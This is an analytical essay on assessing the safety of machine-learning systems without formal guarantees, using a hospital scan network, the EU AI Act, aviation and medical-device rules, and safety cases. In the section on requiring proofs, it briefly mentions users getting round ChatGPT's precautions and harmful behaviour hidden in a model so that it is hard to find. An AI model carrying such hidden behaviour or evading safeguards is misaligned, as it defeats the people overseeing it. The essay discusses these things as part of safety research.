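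Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use bridges to argue that theory makes a large difference. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper understanding of engineering with bringing the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Better steel and regular inspections presumably also helped. The theory let engineers calculate the load on a particular beam from its dimensions and the measured strength of its material, which is quite unlike a PAC guarantee that has to hold for every distribution.

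The first premise is therefore too narrow. Judging something safe requires some reason to expect that past results will carry over to new cases. That reason can be a law relating error to the amount of data, but it can also be a known mechanism or a long record. Before training a new kind of network, the hospital has at best a short record of roughly similar projects.

### From error to harm

The second premise fails in a different way, because a limit on average error does not limit harm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm by causing an unnecessary second examination, and a missed condition does 1,000. Among 10,000 patients, 50 of whom are sick, a network with a true error of 1 percent makes about 100 mistakes. If they are all false alarms, the harm is 100 units. If the network misses all 50 sick patients and raises 50 false alarms, the harm is 50,050 units, about 500 times as much.

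The hospital could try to repair this by using harm itself as the loss. Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss with a known maximum $B$, but the margin grows in proportion to $B$:

$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\text{average harm in the test}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $B=1{,}000$ and 2,000 test scans, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 27 units per patient. This margin is useless, because a network that misses every sick patient does only 5 units of harm per patient. Bernstein's inequality, which can account for how rare the condition is, gives a limit of about 4.4 units if the test shows no harm. That barely rules out a network that misses every sick patient. The hospital needs more cases as the worst possible harm increases, and if nobody can put a maximum on that harm, neither inequality gives a limit.

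*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar problem with methods that secure some property, such as honesty, in all but a small share of cases. If that share is 1 in 10,000 and users send a million queries a day, 100 answers a day fall outside the guarantee. In some settings, a single one could do large-scale harm. The agenda's examples of failures range from a typo in a discharge note to a recommended dose 100 times the proper amount. The institute asks whether theory could also limit the size of the harm, given assumptions about an attacker's power, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

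Some harms leave no chance to learn from them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, discusses such irreversible changes, or "traps", in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). If one of two buttons is harmless, the other does irreparable damage, and nothing shows which is which, no learner can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as somebody who knows the answer, because one wrong press is enough to do the damage. A system that learns by acting may face this problem, unlike the hospital's network, which learns from old scans.

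Harm also depends on what people do with a system's answers. An error does no harm if a radiologist catches it, and a correct answer can lead to a dangerous operation for a condition that would never have troubled the patient. Judging harm therefore means looking at outcomes, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the surrounding world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

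So even with a tight learning guarantee, the hospital would still lack much of what it needs to judge harm. Replacing the deep network with the scoring rule would not help, because there are so few sick patients that the rule's guarantee for them is vacuous.

### What is missing and what only comes late

The third premise, that deep networks have no usable guarantee before training, is right about the classical bounds, but it describes what researchers know now, which can change. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, already satisfies a guarantee of the right general form. On this view, researchers can't yet describe its assumptions or how fast the system approaches the best possible behaviour. Even if that is true, the hospital cannot use the guarantee until researchers can state it.

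Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. A safe system must never make a false claim, and a generally intelligent one must always match or exceed human capability. A hospital that would accept a miss rate of 1 percent needs a much weaker safety guarantee.

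Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. Many popular summaries took this to mean that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects that this would make formal verification, the established field of proving properties of programs, look futile. Results of this type rule out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, especially one they designed with a proof in mind.

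The third premise also confuses a small gap with a low error. The hospital can limit the gap in advance by accepting only networks that compress to a fixed small size. But no method, deep or shallow, guarantees low error before anyone has seen data, unless someone assumes that its class contains a good rule.

The fourth premise, that nothing else supports a judgement of risk as well as a learning guarantee does, is false for judgements made after training but before use. At that stage, a test on held-out data gives limits on the risk that are just as well supported. The premise is nearly true before training, because predictions from learning curves and scaling laws come without a stated chance of being wrong.

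A test is still weaker than the proofs that engineers can sometimes give for ordinary software. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) rank three kinds of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee rules out failure completely, which they consider infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee rules out failure with a given probability, but they know of no practical method that gives a tight one. They therefore aim for a statistical guarantee, which limits the error rate at a stated level of confidence.

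Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network can achieve even this on its own, so they propose adding a monitor. The monitor groups past cases by how similarly the network represents them and draws a box around each group. It accepts the network's answer to a new case that lands in a box of past successes and rejects it in a box of past failures. The number of past cases in a box determines how low an upper limit can be set on the error rate inside it. If a box holds ten of the hospital's sick patients, all correctly flagged, the limit is again 26 percent, and strictly speaking even this requires ten patients who played no part in drawing the box. The monitor therefore adds no evidence about rare cases, but it can help the hospital notice a scan that lands in no box and send it to a radiologist. They left deriving an overall guarantee to future work.

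The argument supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. Before training, nobody can guarantee, with a stated chance of being wrong, that a deep network will have low error. For kinds of cases too rare to test, nobody can guarantee this before use either.

### Two systems with the same score

A thought experiment separates the value of a guarantee from that of a test. The hospital has two systems, and each makes 20 mistakes on the 2,000 test scans and finds all ten sick patients. One is the scoring rule, whose guarantee the hospital calculated before collecting any data, and the other is a deep network without a guarantee.

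For next year's patients, the guarantee adds practically nothing to the test. The test shows that both systems have a true error of at most about 1.45 percent and a miss rate of at most 26 percent. If the scoring rule's training error was 1 percent, its guarantee shows only that the true error is at most 8.6 percent, which is a looser limit than the test gives. Neither the test nor the guarantee covers the unusual form of the condition or a new scanner.

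The difference lies in how the hospital got the two systems. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. A trained system is like an espresso machine, and a training method is like the factory that makes the machines. The hospital's tests sampled cups from two machines, but the guarantee is about one of the training methods, which corresponds to a factory.

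This matters if the hospital orders another machine. If it retrains the scoring rule on 10,000 new scans, it can again expect, before running any test, a gap of at most 7.6 points. It has no such assurance for the network. The guarantee also helps if an engineer has secretly tried 100 versions on the test scans and reported the best. That invalidates the limits from the test, but the guarantee still holds because it uses only the training scans.

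The hospital might feel that it knows the scoring rule better in other ways. It can read the 20 weights and calculate how the score would change if a new scanner made every image slightly brighter. It can do this because the rule is simple. If the rule were unreadable but a mathematician had certified the size of its class, the hospital would have the same guarantee but couldn't do the calculation. People who regret that deep networks lack guarantees may often want this kind of understanding instead.

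### Measurable chances and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the future. He reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, as with dice or fire insurance, and spoke of "uncertainty" where they cannot. The hospital faces both:

| What the hospital does not know on the first day | When it can find out | Whether it can measure the chance |
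|---|---|---|
| Whether its sample will be unlucky | Never with certainty | Yes, because it chooses $\delta$ |
| How low the training error will be | After training | Only roughly, from similar projects |
| The true error for patients like the present ones | After testing, within a margin | Not yet |
| The miss rate for the unusual form | In use, perhaps after many years | No |
| Whether the scanner or the patients will change | In use | No |

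Training and testing resolve the unknowns in the second and third rows while the hospital can still decide not to use the network. The unknowns in the last two rows are more serious because the hospital can resolve them only by using the network. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that no design can remove the resulting uncertainty in advance. He therefore treats detecting shift and uncertainty as a research question in its own right.

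Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti deny that Knight's distinction is fundamental, because a person can always state the odds at which they would bet. The hospital's engineers could name a probability that the supplier will change the scanner, but one sensible engineer might say 5 percent and another 50, with no record to show which is closer. Such a number can help someone decide consistently, but it isn't a measured chance.

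### How much evidence is enough

Even a measured chance does not settle whether the hospital should use the network. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis always involves a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so people have to decide when it is strong enough based on how bad a mistake would be. His examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

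In a simple case, the required probability follows from the costs. Suppose using a bad network is $k$ times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Using the network then does less expected harm than rejecting it if the probability that it is good exceeds

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The hospital needs a probability of 95 percent if $k$ is 19 and 99.9 percent if $k$ is 999. The same test results can therefore justify using a network that sorts the waiting list but not one that sends patients home.

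Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report only probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An evaluator could follow this advice and report that the network found all ten sick patients. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter earlier, when researchers decide what counts as evidence. In one of her examples, a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists disagreed about whether slides of rat livers showed cancer. The hospital's radiologists face the same problem with a doubtful shadow. A network that ignores the shadow has a perfect score if they label it "clear", but has missed a patient if they label it "condition".

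The weakest point of the argument from missing guarantees is its assumption that only theorem-like grounds are enough. Mathematics does not set that standard, because how strong the grounds must be depends on the consequences of being wrong, a consideration known as inductive risk. Demanding theorem-like grounds is reasonable where one failure would be catastrophic, but much too strict for a program that recommends films.

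### Trust without understanding

Durán and Formanek offer another reply, originally for computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

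- checks of the program against its mathematics and against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider rather weak by itself

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán applies the idea to algorithms in general. He stresses that such evidence lies outside the algorithm, so nobody has to inspect its inner workings.

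This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the hospital must understand its network before trusting its output. It is less helpful at the start of the project, because most of the evidence requires a finished network. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since networks trained on the same scans may make the same mistakes.

Even the useless network that answers "clear" to every scan is right "most of the time", so by this standard a doctor would be justified in believing it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a related objection to reliabilism in 1998, known as the generality problem. Each answer belongs to many processes, such as "reading scans", "reading scans of sick patients" and "reading scans of the unusual form", and each process has its own success rate. Reliabilism needs a principled way to choose among them, because the choice determines whether the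 hospital's network counts as reliable.

Durán and Formanek concede a third difficulty, which is that evidence for reliability has to come from reliable methods, whose reliability needs evidence too, and they cannot say where the chain ends. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an application of their view to medicine, adds that acting on an algorithm's answer may require stricter standards than believing it. A doctor who believes that a patient is probably healthy can still have good reason to order another test. The summary concludes that algorithms are unlikely to replace physicians altogether and that it would be undesirable if they did.

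### The case for requiring proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of danger, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They note that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Somebody might also hide a harmful behaviour in a model so well that finding it is as hard as breaking a code. Testing a model on typical queries offers little protection against an opponent who searches for unusual ones.

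The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. The network can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on the missing learning guarantees, which would cover performance measures they consider too narrow for safety.

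Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 90 percent after 1,000 steps but only 37 percent after 10,000. Where nobody can state probabilities, as with human behaviour, the model can list possibilities, and the proof must cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them.

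These are good replies, but they help the hospital very little. One of the paper's examples is a medical system whose specification requires precise diagnoses and whose world model is a model of the human body. To verify that a scan labelled "clear" comes from a healthy patient, the hospital would need a world model that can detect from the scan whether the condition is present, and it could then use that model to make the diagnosis. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a good strategy for playing it, so a world model may be much simpler than the system it checks. This is true of many control problems too, but it seems much less true of recognising things in images, where engineers turned to learning because nobody could write down the rules.

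Kosoy's programme aims more directly at the missing guarantees. She wants a general mathematical theory of agents that would show which facts a system can learn and how much data it needs, including whether an AI could learn human values in a practical amount of time. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes her method as "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers state precise criteria for safety and then look for algorithms that provably meet them. She argues that data without theory are a poor basis for predictions about new domains or larger systems. She also concedes that a proof still leaves its assumptions to be justified, just as a provably secure login does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic about the programme but thought that most of the work remained and would not predict whether it would be finished in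 time.

### Critics of proof-based safety

One of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing software. The methods that Bensalem and colleagues surveyed in 2023 for proving one-sided limits on a network's sensitivity to small changes handled networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. His objection is strong against proofs about a network's weights, but Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid it by verifying the outputs.

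His other main objection, which applies to them directly, is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Better tools for finding proofs would not answer this objection, since the difficulty lies in the assumptions. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that any DNA a machine makes is safe for humans. He says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

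The two sides do agree on some points. A DNA machine that provably will not make any pathogen on a fixed list is a much more modest goal, and Dalrymple and colleagues count something similar among the easier early applications. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio, and they include testing in it. Proofs seem most useful for the systems around a network. For example, the hospital could prove that its software never files a scan as "clear" until a radiologist has opened it, even though nobody can prove that the radiologist or the network will read the scan correctly.

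### Relying on tests or holding back

The best case for relying on empirical evidence is that it has worked for medicines and drivers, and that the hospital can often collect it without putting anyone in danger. The network could run silently while radiologists read every scan as before. With 10,000 scans a year, the hospital would see about 50 sick patients. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, it would need 299 sick patients with none missed, which would take about six years. Ten similar hospitals could collect that many together in about seven months. They would still overlook patients whom both the radiologists and the network missed, unless somebody followed up the people they had sent home.

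This approach is weak where a single failure would be intolerable, or where the system faces opponents who adapt to it. The precautionary principle is the usual argument for holding back in these cases. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology.

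The main objection to the strong versions, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that they forbid every option, because doing nothing is dangerous too. Suppose the hospital's radiologists miss 10 percent of sick patients, or 5 a year, and the network would catch half of those. Waiting six years for better evidence would leave about 15 patients without a timely diagnosis. But replacing the radiologists with a network that missed 26 percent, a rate that a perfect result on ten sick patients cannot exclude, would raise the number of missed patients from 5 to 13 a year. Applying a precautionary rule only to the network's mistakes would leave out the 15 patients whose diagnoses waiting would delay.

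In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle that avoids much of this problem. He would prepare for the worst case only if there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and the other options could end in disaster. The first condition is Knight's uncertainty. The hospital does not meet the second, because it wants the network in order to find more sick patients. It can use the network as a second reader, with a radiologist still examining every scan, provided that the radiologists don't become less careful because they expect the network to catch their mistakes.

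Gardiner's conditions fit some other uses better. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of research up to January 2023, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) warned that conventional deep learning can be unfit for tasks where data are scarce. If such a task could also cause an irreversible disaster, and a slower method works tolerably well, the case for waiting is strong. The hardest cases are those where the possible disaster and the possible benefit are both very large. Gardiner's principle does not apply to them, and the evidence needed to decide may be available only after the system is in use.

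## How regulators and engineers assess systems without guarantees

Regulators cannot always wait for evidence from use, because they have to decide whether that use may begin. Most ask developers to account for their data, pass a test, limit the system's use and monitor it afterwards, but do not ask for a learning guarantee. The rules usually contain a word such as "sufficient" or "appropriate" where a usable theorem would supply a number.

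### Data and testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring or policing, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The hospital's network would probably be in the second group.

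*Article 10*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, to assess the "availability, quantity and suitability of the data sets that are needed". The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, look for gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to close them. The hospital can estimate on the first day that it will have about 50 sick patients, but it cannot calculate how many it needs, because the classical bounds give absurd numbers and learning curves give unreliable ones. It would have to argue from similar projects or a pilot study, and the article contains no figure for checking that argument.

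The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. A random sample of the hospital's scans is representative, yet only about two of the 10,000 training scans show the unusual form of the condition. A representative sample can therefore be inadequate for rare cases. The article allows several datasets to meet the criteria in combination, so the hospital could keep its random sample to measure how the network does on ordinary patients and add scans of sick patients from other hospitals.

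If the purpose requires it, the data must also account for the place and setting of use, so a provider that wants to sell the network to rural clinics can't rely on urban scans alone. This requirement addresses only the distribution shifts that the provider can foresee.

Testing comes under *Article 9*, also in the European Commission's edition, which requires risk management throughout a system's life. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before they sell the system or put it into service. "Prior" means before the test here, so a provider can comply with evidence that becomes available only after training. Fixing the threshold early stops the provider from lowering it after a disappointing result, but a weak threshold can be fixed early too. The hospital could choose any of these for its 2,000 test scans:

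| Threshold fixed in advance | Does a network that always answers "clear" pass? | Can a good network pass? |
|---|---|---|
| True error of at most 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence | Usually | Yes |
| All ten sick patients found | No | Yes |
| Miss rate of at most 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence | No | No, the test needs 59 sick patients |
| Miss rate of at most 1 percent for the unusual form, at 95 percent confidence | No | No, the test needs about 7,500 sick patients |

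The thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a competent assessor would reject the one in the first row. Choosing between the next two is harder, because finding ten patients is weak evidence and the stricter threshold cannot be verified with the hospital's data. Article 9 does not specify whether a "probabilistic" threshold needs a confidence level or can be just an error rate.

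*Article 15*, as the European Commission published it before the 2026 amendments, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, links the level to the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state of the art is a weak standard for a rare condition, because every developer may have too few examples of it.

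Article 15 also doesn't mention a margin of uncertainty. The hospital could declare that its network found 100 percent of sick patients in the test. Doctors would need to know that the test included only ten sick patients, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of 26 percent. The benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage could fix this.

After testing and other precautions, someone still has to judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Article 9 covers only risks that better design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. Training can't give the hospital the knowledge it lacks about the unusual form, but the hospital can warn doctors that the test included no patients with it. Whether a warning is enough depends on how bad a missed case would be, and the law leaves that to human judgement.

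### Later deadlines and missing standards

The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them that summer through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is unclear. A private hospital that introduced its network in July 2028 and did not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the new duties.

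One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline in August.

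The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), its presumption covers Article 17, on the provider's quality management system. It therefore provides no presumption about whether the hospital has enough data or a suitable threshold. Those questions are closer to other standards the Commission requested, which include risk management and dataset quality, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the risk-management standard and one on trustworthiness as still under development.

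The committees that write these standards may decide much of what "sufficient" means. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about their work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The committees cannot supply a number that researchers don't have, but they could require a confidence interval for every group of patients, which would at least show where data are scarce.

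### Data protection

Data-protection law limits how much personal information an organisation may collect. The EDPS guidance of 2025 tells EU institutions to give a system enough data to work accurately while limiting personal data to what the purpose requires. Both instructions depend on how much data the system needs, which is unknown. If nobody can calculate how many scans a network needs, nobody can show beforehand that 10,000 are too few or that 100,000 are too many.

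The EDPS suggests checking which types of data are useful before starting full training, and training on a well-chosen sample where possible. A learning curve from a small pilot would be a reasonable way to justify asking for more data.

The guidance recommends reducing overfitting by stopping training when results on separate validation data get worse, simplifying the model, penalising large weights, or randomly switching off neurons during training. These measures may help the hospital use its scans better, but the hospital can't use them to work out how many scans it needs.

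Some of the advice also conflicts. To avoid bias, the EDPS recommends matching the training data to the cases expected in use. To improve accuracy, it recommends a balanced dataset in which each category is equally represented. The hospital can't do both when only 1 patient in 200 is sick. If it trains on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a score of 0.9 may mean a 90 percent probability of the condition in that artificial mixture. For an ordinary patient, the same scan would then mean a probability of only about 4 percent:

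$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{199}\approx 0.045\ \text{(odds)},\qquad \frac{0.045}{1+0.045}\approx 4.3\%.$$

Balancing the training data may help the network recognise the condition, but the hospital then has to correct the network's scores and test the corrected scores on a realistic mix of patients.

Most hospitals come under the EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, rather than the rules for EU institutions. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a training course, explains that the GDPR requires organisations to match their measures to the risks for the people whose data they process. It warns against what Deborah Raji and colleagues called the fallacy of functionality, the belief that a system works because it exists. One of its examples is a program that diagnoses heart disease from chest images and is used on a patient with situs inversus, a condition in which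 the organs are mirrored. About 1 person in 10,000 has it, so a random set of 10,000 patients' scans has a more than one-in-three chance of including none with the condition.

The EDPS accepts that an institution may be unable to reduce a system's risks by reasonable means. The institution must then consult the EDPS and find another solution to its problem. This requirement addresses a shortage of data, although the guidance does not define when an institution must give up.

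### Aircraft

According to Mondaq, the AI Act leaves civil aviation mostly to aviation-specific legislation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has dealt with learning theory more directly than most regulators.

Certifiers of conventional aircraft software expect developers of the most critical programs to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it. They do not expect a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours, which no feasible test could establish. Tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

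EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked on a substitute, which they called learning assurance, in two reports published in 2020 and 2021 under the title *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. A developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data cover them, documents the training and checks the trained network on separate data. The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper on machine learning turned this approach into a list of objectives, one of which is to provide quantifiable bounds on generalization.

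An applicant with a large network could not usefully meet that objective with a classical theorem, and a compression-based bound would be much looser than one from a held-out test. The held-out test is therefore the natural choice, if EASA accepts its result as a bound.

Safety engineers may still need a different number. Suppose a network locates the runway in camera images, and the developer tests it on a million images from 500 landings. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so the developer cannot treat them as a million independent examples. If the system guides all 500 landings without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6 percent per landing, which is far too high for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

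In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. This restriction probably contributes more to safety than any available generalization bound, as long as the pilot has time to notice a mistake and correct it.

### Medical devices

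The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software similar to the hospital's network, which flags urgent scans so that a specialist reads them sooner. The federal rule for these products requires the test data to contain enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types for the manufacturer to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval.

An interval for each group is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because it is wide when the group has few patients. The hospital's test set would probably contain nobody with the unusual form, so the interval for that group would run from 0 to 100 percent. However, the rule does not set a maximum width for the interval or list every group that matters.

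In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medicine. The principles call for training and test samples of "adequate size" but give no general number. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends using data that represent the intended patients, keeping test data separate from development, and reporting results for relevant subgroups.

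The lack of a universal number is reasonable for testing, because once a manufacturer has chosen a claim, such as a miss rate below 5 percent, ordinary statistics determine how large the test must be. There is no equally reliable calculation for training, but a regulator can often do without one. If the test is large and appropriate, it matters little whether the network learned from 10,000 scans or 100,000. The manufacturer takes the financial risk that its training data turn out to be inadequate.

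Updates complicate testing because they change the network that passed. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This works well for a planned retraining on more scans, but each retrained network must be tested on scans from a new set of sick patients.

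### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument. Safety cases suit systems without guarantees because they can combine tests, calculations and expert judgement.

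Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete example for a learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2022). SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with radar and a camera, and it runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument into six steps:

1. **Scope.** The system must brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and only then. The developers restrict the claim to a simple road environment, which removes many of the situations a real car would meet.
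2. **Requirements.** They translate this goal into targets for the network, such as detecting at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. Engineering judgement connects this percentage to the safety of the car.
3. **Data.** They argue that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. "Complete" can only refer to the kinds of situation somebody thought to include.
4. **Training.** They document how they chose and trained the network. These records make mistakes easier to find but don't limit the true error.
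5. **Verification.** They measure the network's performance on separate images. This is where a statistical claim takes the place of a learning guarantee.
6. **Deployment.** They test the network as part of the whole braking system, again in the simulator.

The network could be right about 93 percent of all images and still always miss the same few people. If it misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat in one image, it will probably miss that pedestrian in the next. The developers therefore can't calculate the chance of five misses in a row by assuming independent errors, which would give less than two in a million. They have to test whole sequences of images, and a rare kind of pedestrian may be missing from those too.

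SMIRK also checks whether an image resembles the training data, and does not brake if the image looks too unfamiliar. This prevents some dangerous braking for objects that are not people, but it can also stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian who looks unusual.

The published argument is useful because a critic can challenge each of these steps separately. It does not show that the system would be safe on a real road, and Borg and colleagues limited their claim accordingly.

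Researchers have proposed similar cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the model will behave safely although it could do harm, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

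A regulator could demand a safety case before training continues, rather than before release. The developer would test the partly trained model and argue that the next stretch of training is safe. Arguing that the model will be unable to cause harm requires a forecast of what it will learn, and scaling laws often fail to predict particular abilities. Testing more often would reduce the danger but could not rule out a sudden jump in ability between tests. Arguing that outside controls will prevent harm requires a less exact forecast, as long as the controls would also hold against a much more capable model.

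### Reducing what has to be known beforehand

A developer can also reduce the damage an error does by changing how people use the system, most simply by restricting its use. The hospital could apply the network only to adults, only on the scanner that produced its training data, and only as a second reader. It would then need no evidence about children or other scanners. But the hospital can exclude only patients it recognises as different, which rules out excluding those with the unusual form, because it would have to diagnose them first.

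Checks during use are meant to detect problems as they happen. Article 15 mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to make a system robust. The hospital could use a filter that sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist. If the filter refers 5 percent of scans, radiologists get 500 extra scans a year, which may be acceptable. If it catches half of the patients with the unusual form, it still misses about one a year.

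Such checks work only when there is a safe alternative and enough time to use it. A hospital can delay most decisions for a second opinion, but an aircraft just above the runway can't stop while somebody examines an image. The checks also miss high-confidence mistakes on scans that look ordinary.

Staged release limits how many people a bad system can affect before anybody notices. Suppose the network goes into use in steps, and the hospital continues only while it has missed no sick patient. The table uses the exact 95 percent limit at each step:

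| Sick patients so far, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate | Sick patients in the next stage | Average misses in that stage at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 26% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 14% | 20 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 7% | 40 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 7% | 400 | 29 |

If the hospital doubles the total each time, it can expect at most about three misses in the next stage, whatever the scale. If it jumps from 40 patients to 400, the figure is ten times higher. Gradual growth is therefore safer, but the calculation assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the hospital discovers every miss before moving on. If a missed condition takes a year to appear, the hospital has to wait a year after each stage. The confidence level also applies to each row separately, so a long series of stages has more chances to go wrong.

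The first row is the hardest to improve. Without an earlier test, the hospital has no statistical upper limit on the failure rate below 100 percent, so it should make the first stage small enough that even complete failure would be tolerable. That may be impossible if one failure can harm many people who don't use the system. For example, limiting a model to ten users would not make it safe if it could help one of them start an epidemic.

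Monitoring continues after the last stage. Article 9 requires providers to look for further risks using data gathered once a system is on the market. The 2026 amendments also revise the monitoring requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The training chapter *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* says that the GDPR requires an organisation to act if accuracy deteriorates, for example by withdrawing the system from critical tasks.

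The hospital may struggle to notice in time that the network has become less accurate. Suppose the miss rate rises from 5 to 20 percent after a change of scanner. About 12 sick patients arrive each quarter, and the hospital investigates whenever the network misses three or more of them. This rule gives a false alarm in 2 percent of normal quarters, but it detects the higher miss rate in only 44 percent of the quarters after the change. On average, the alarm comes after more than two quarters and about five missed patients, even if the hospital learns of every miss immediately.

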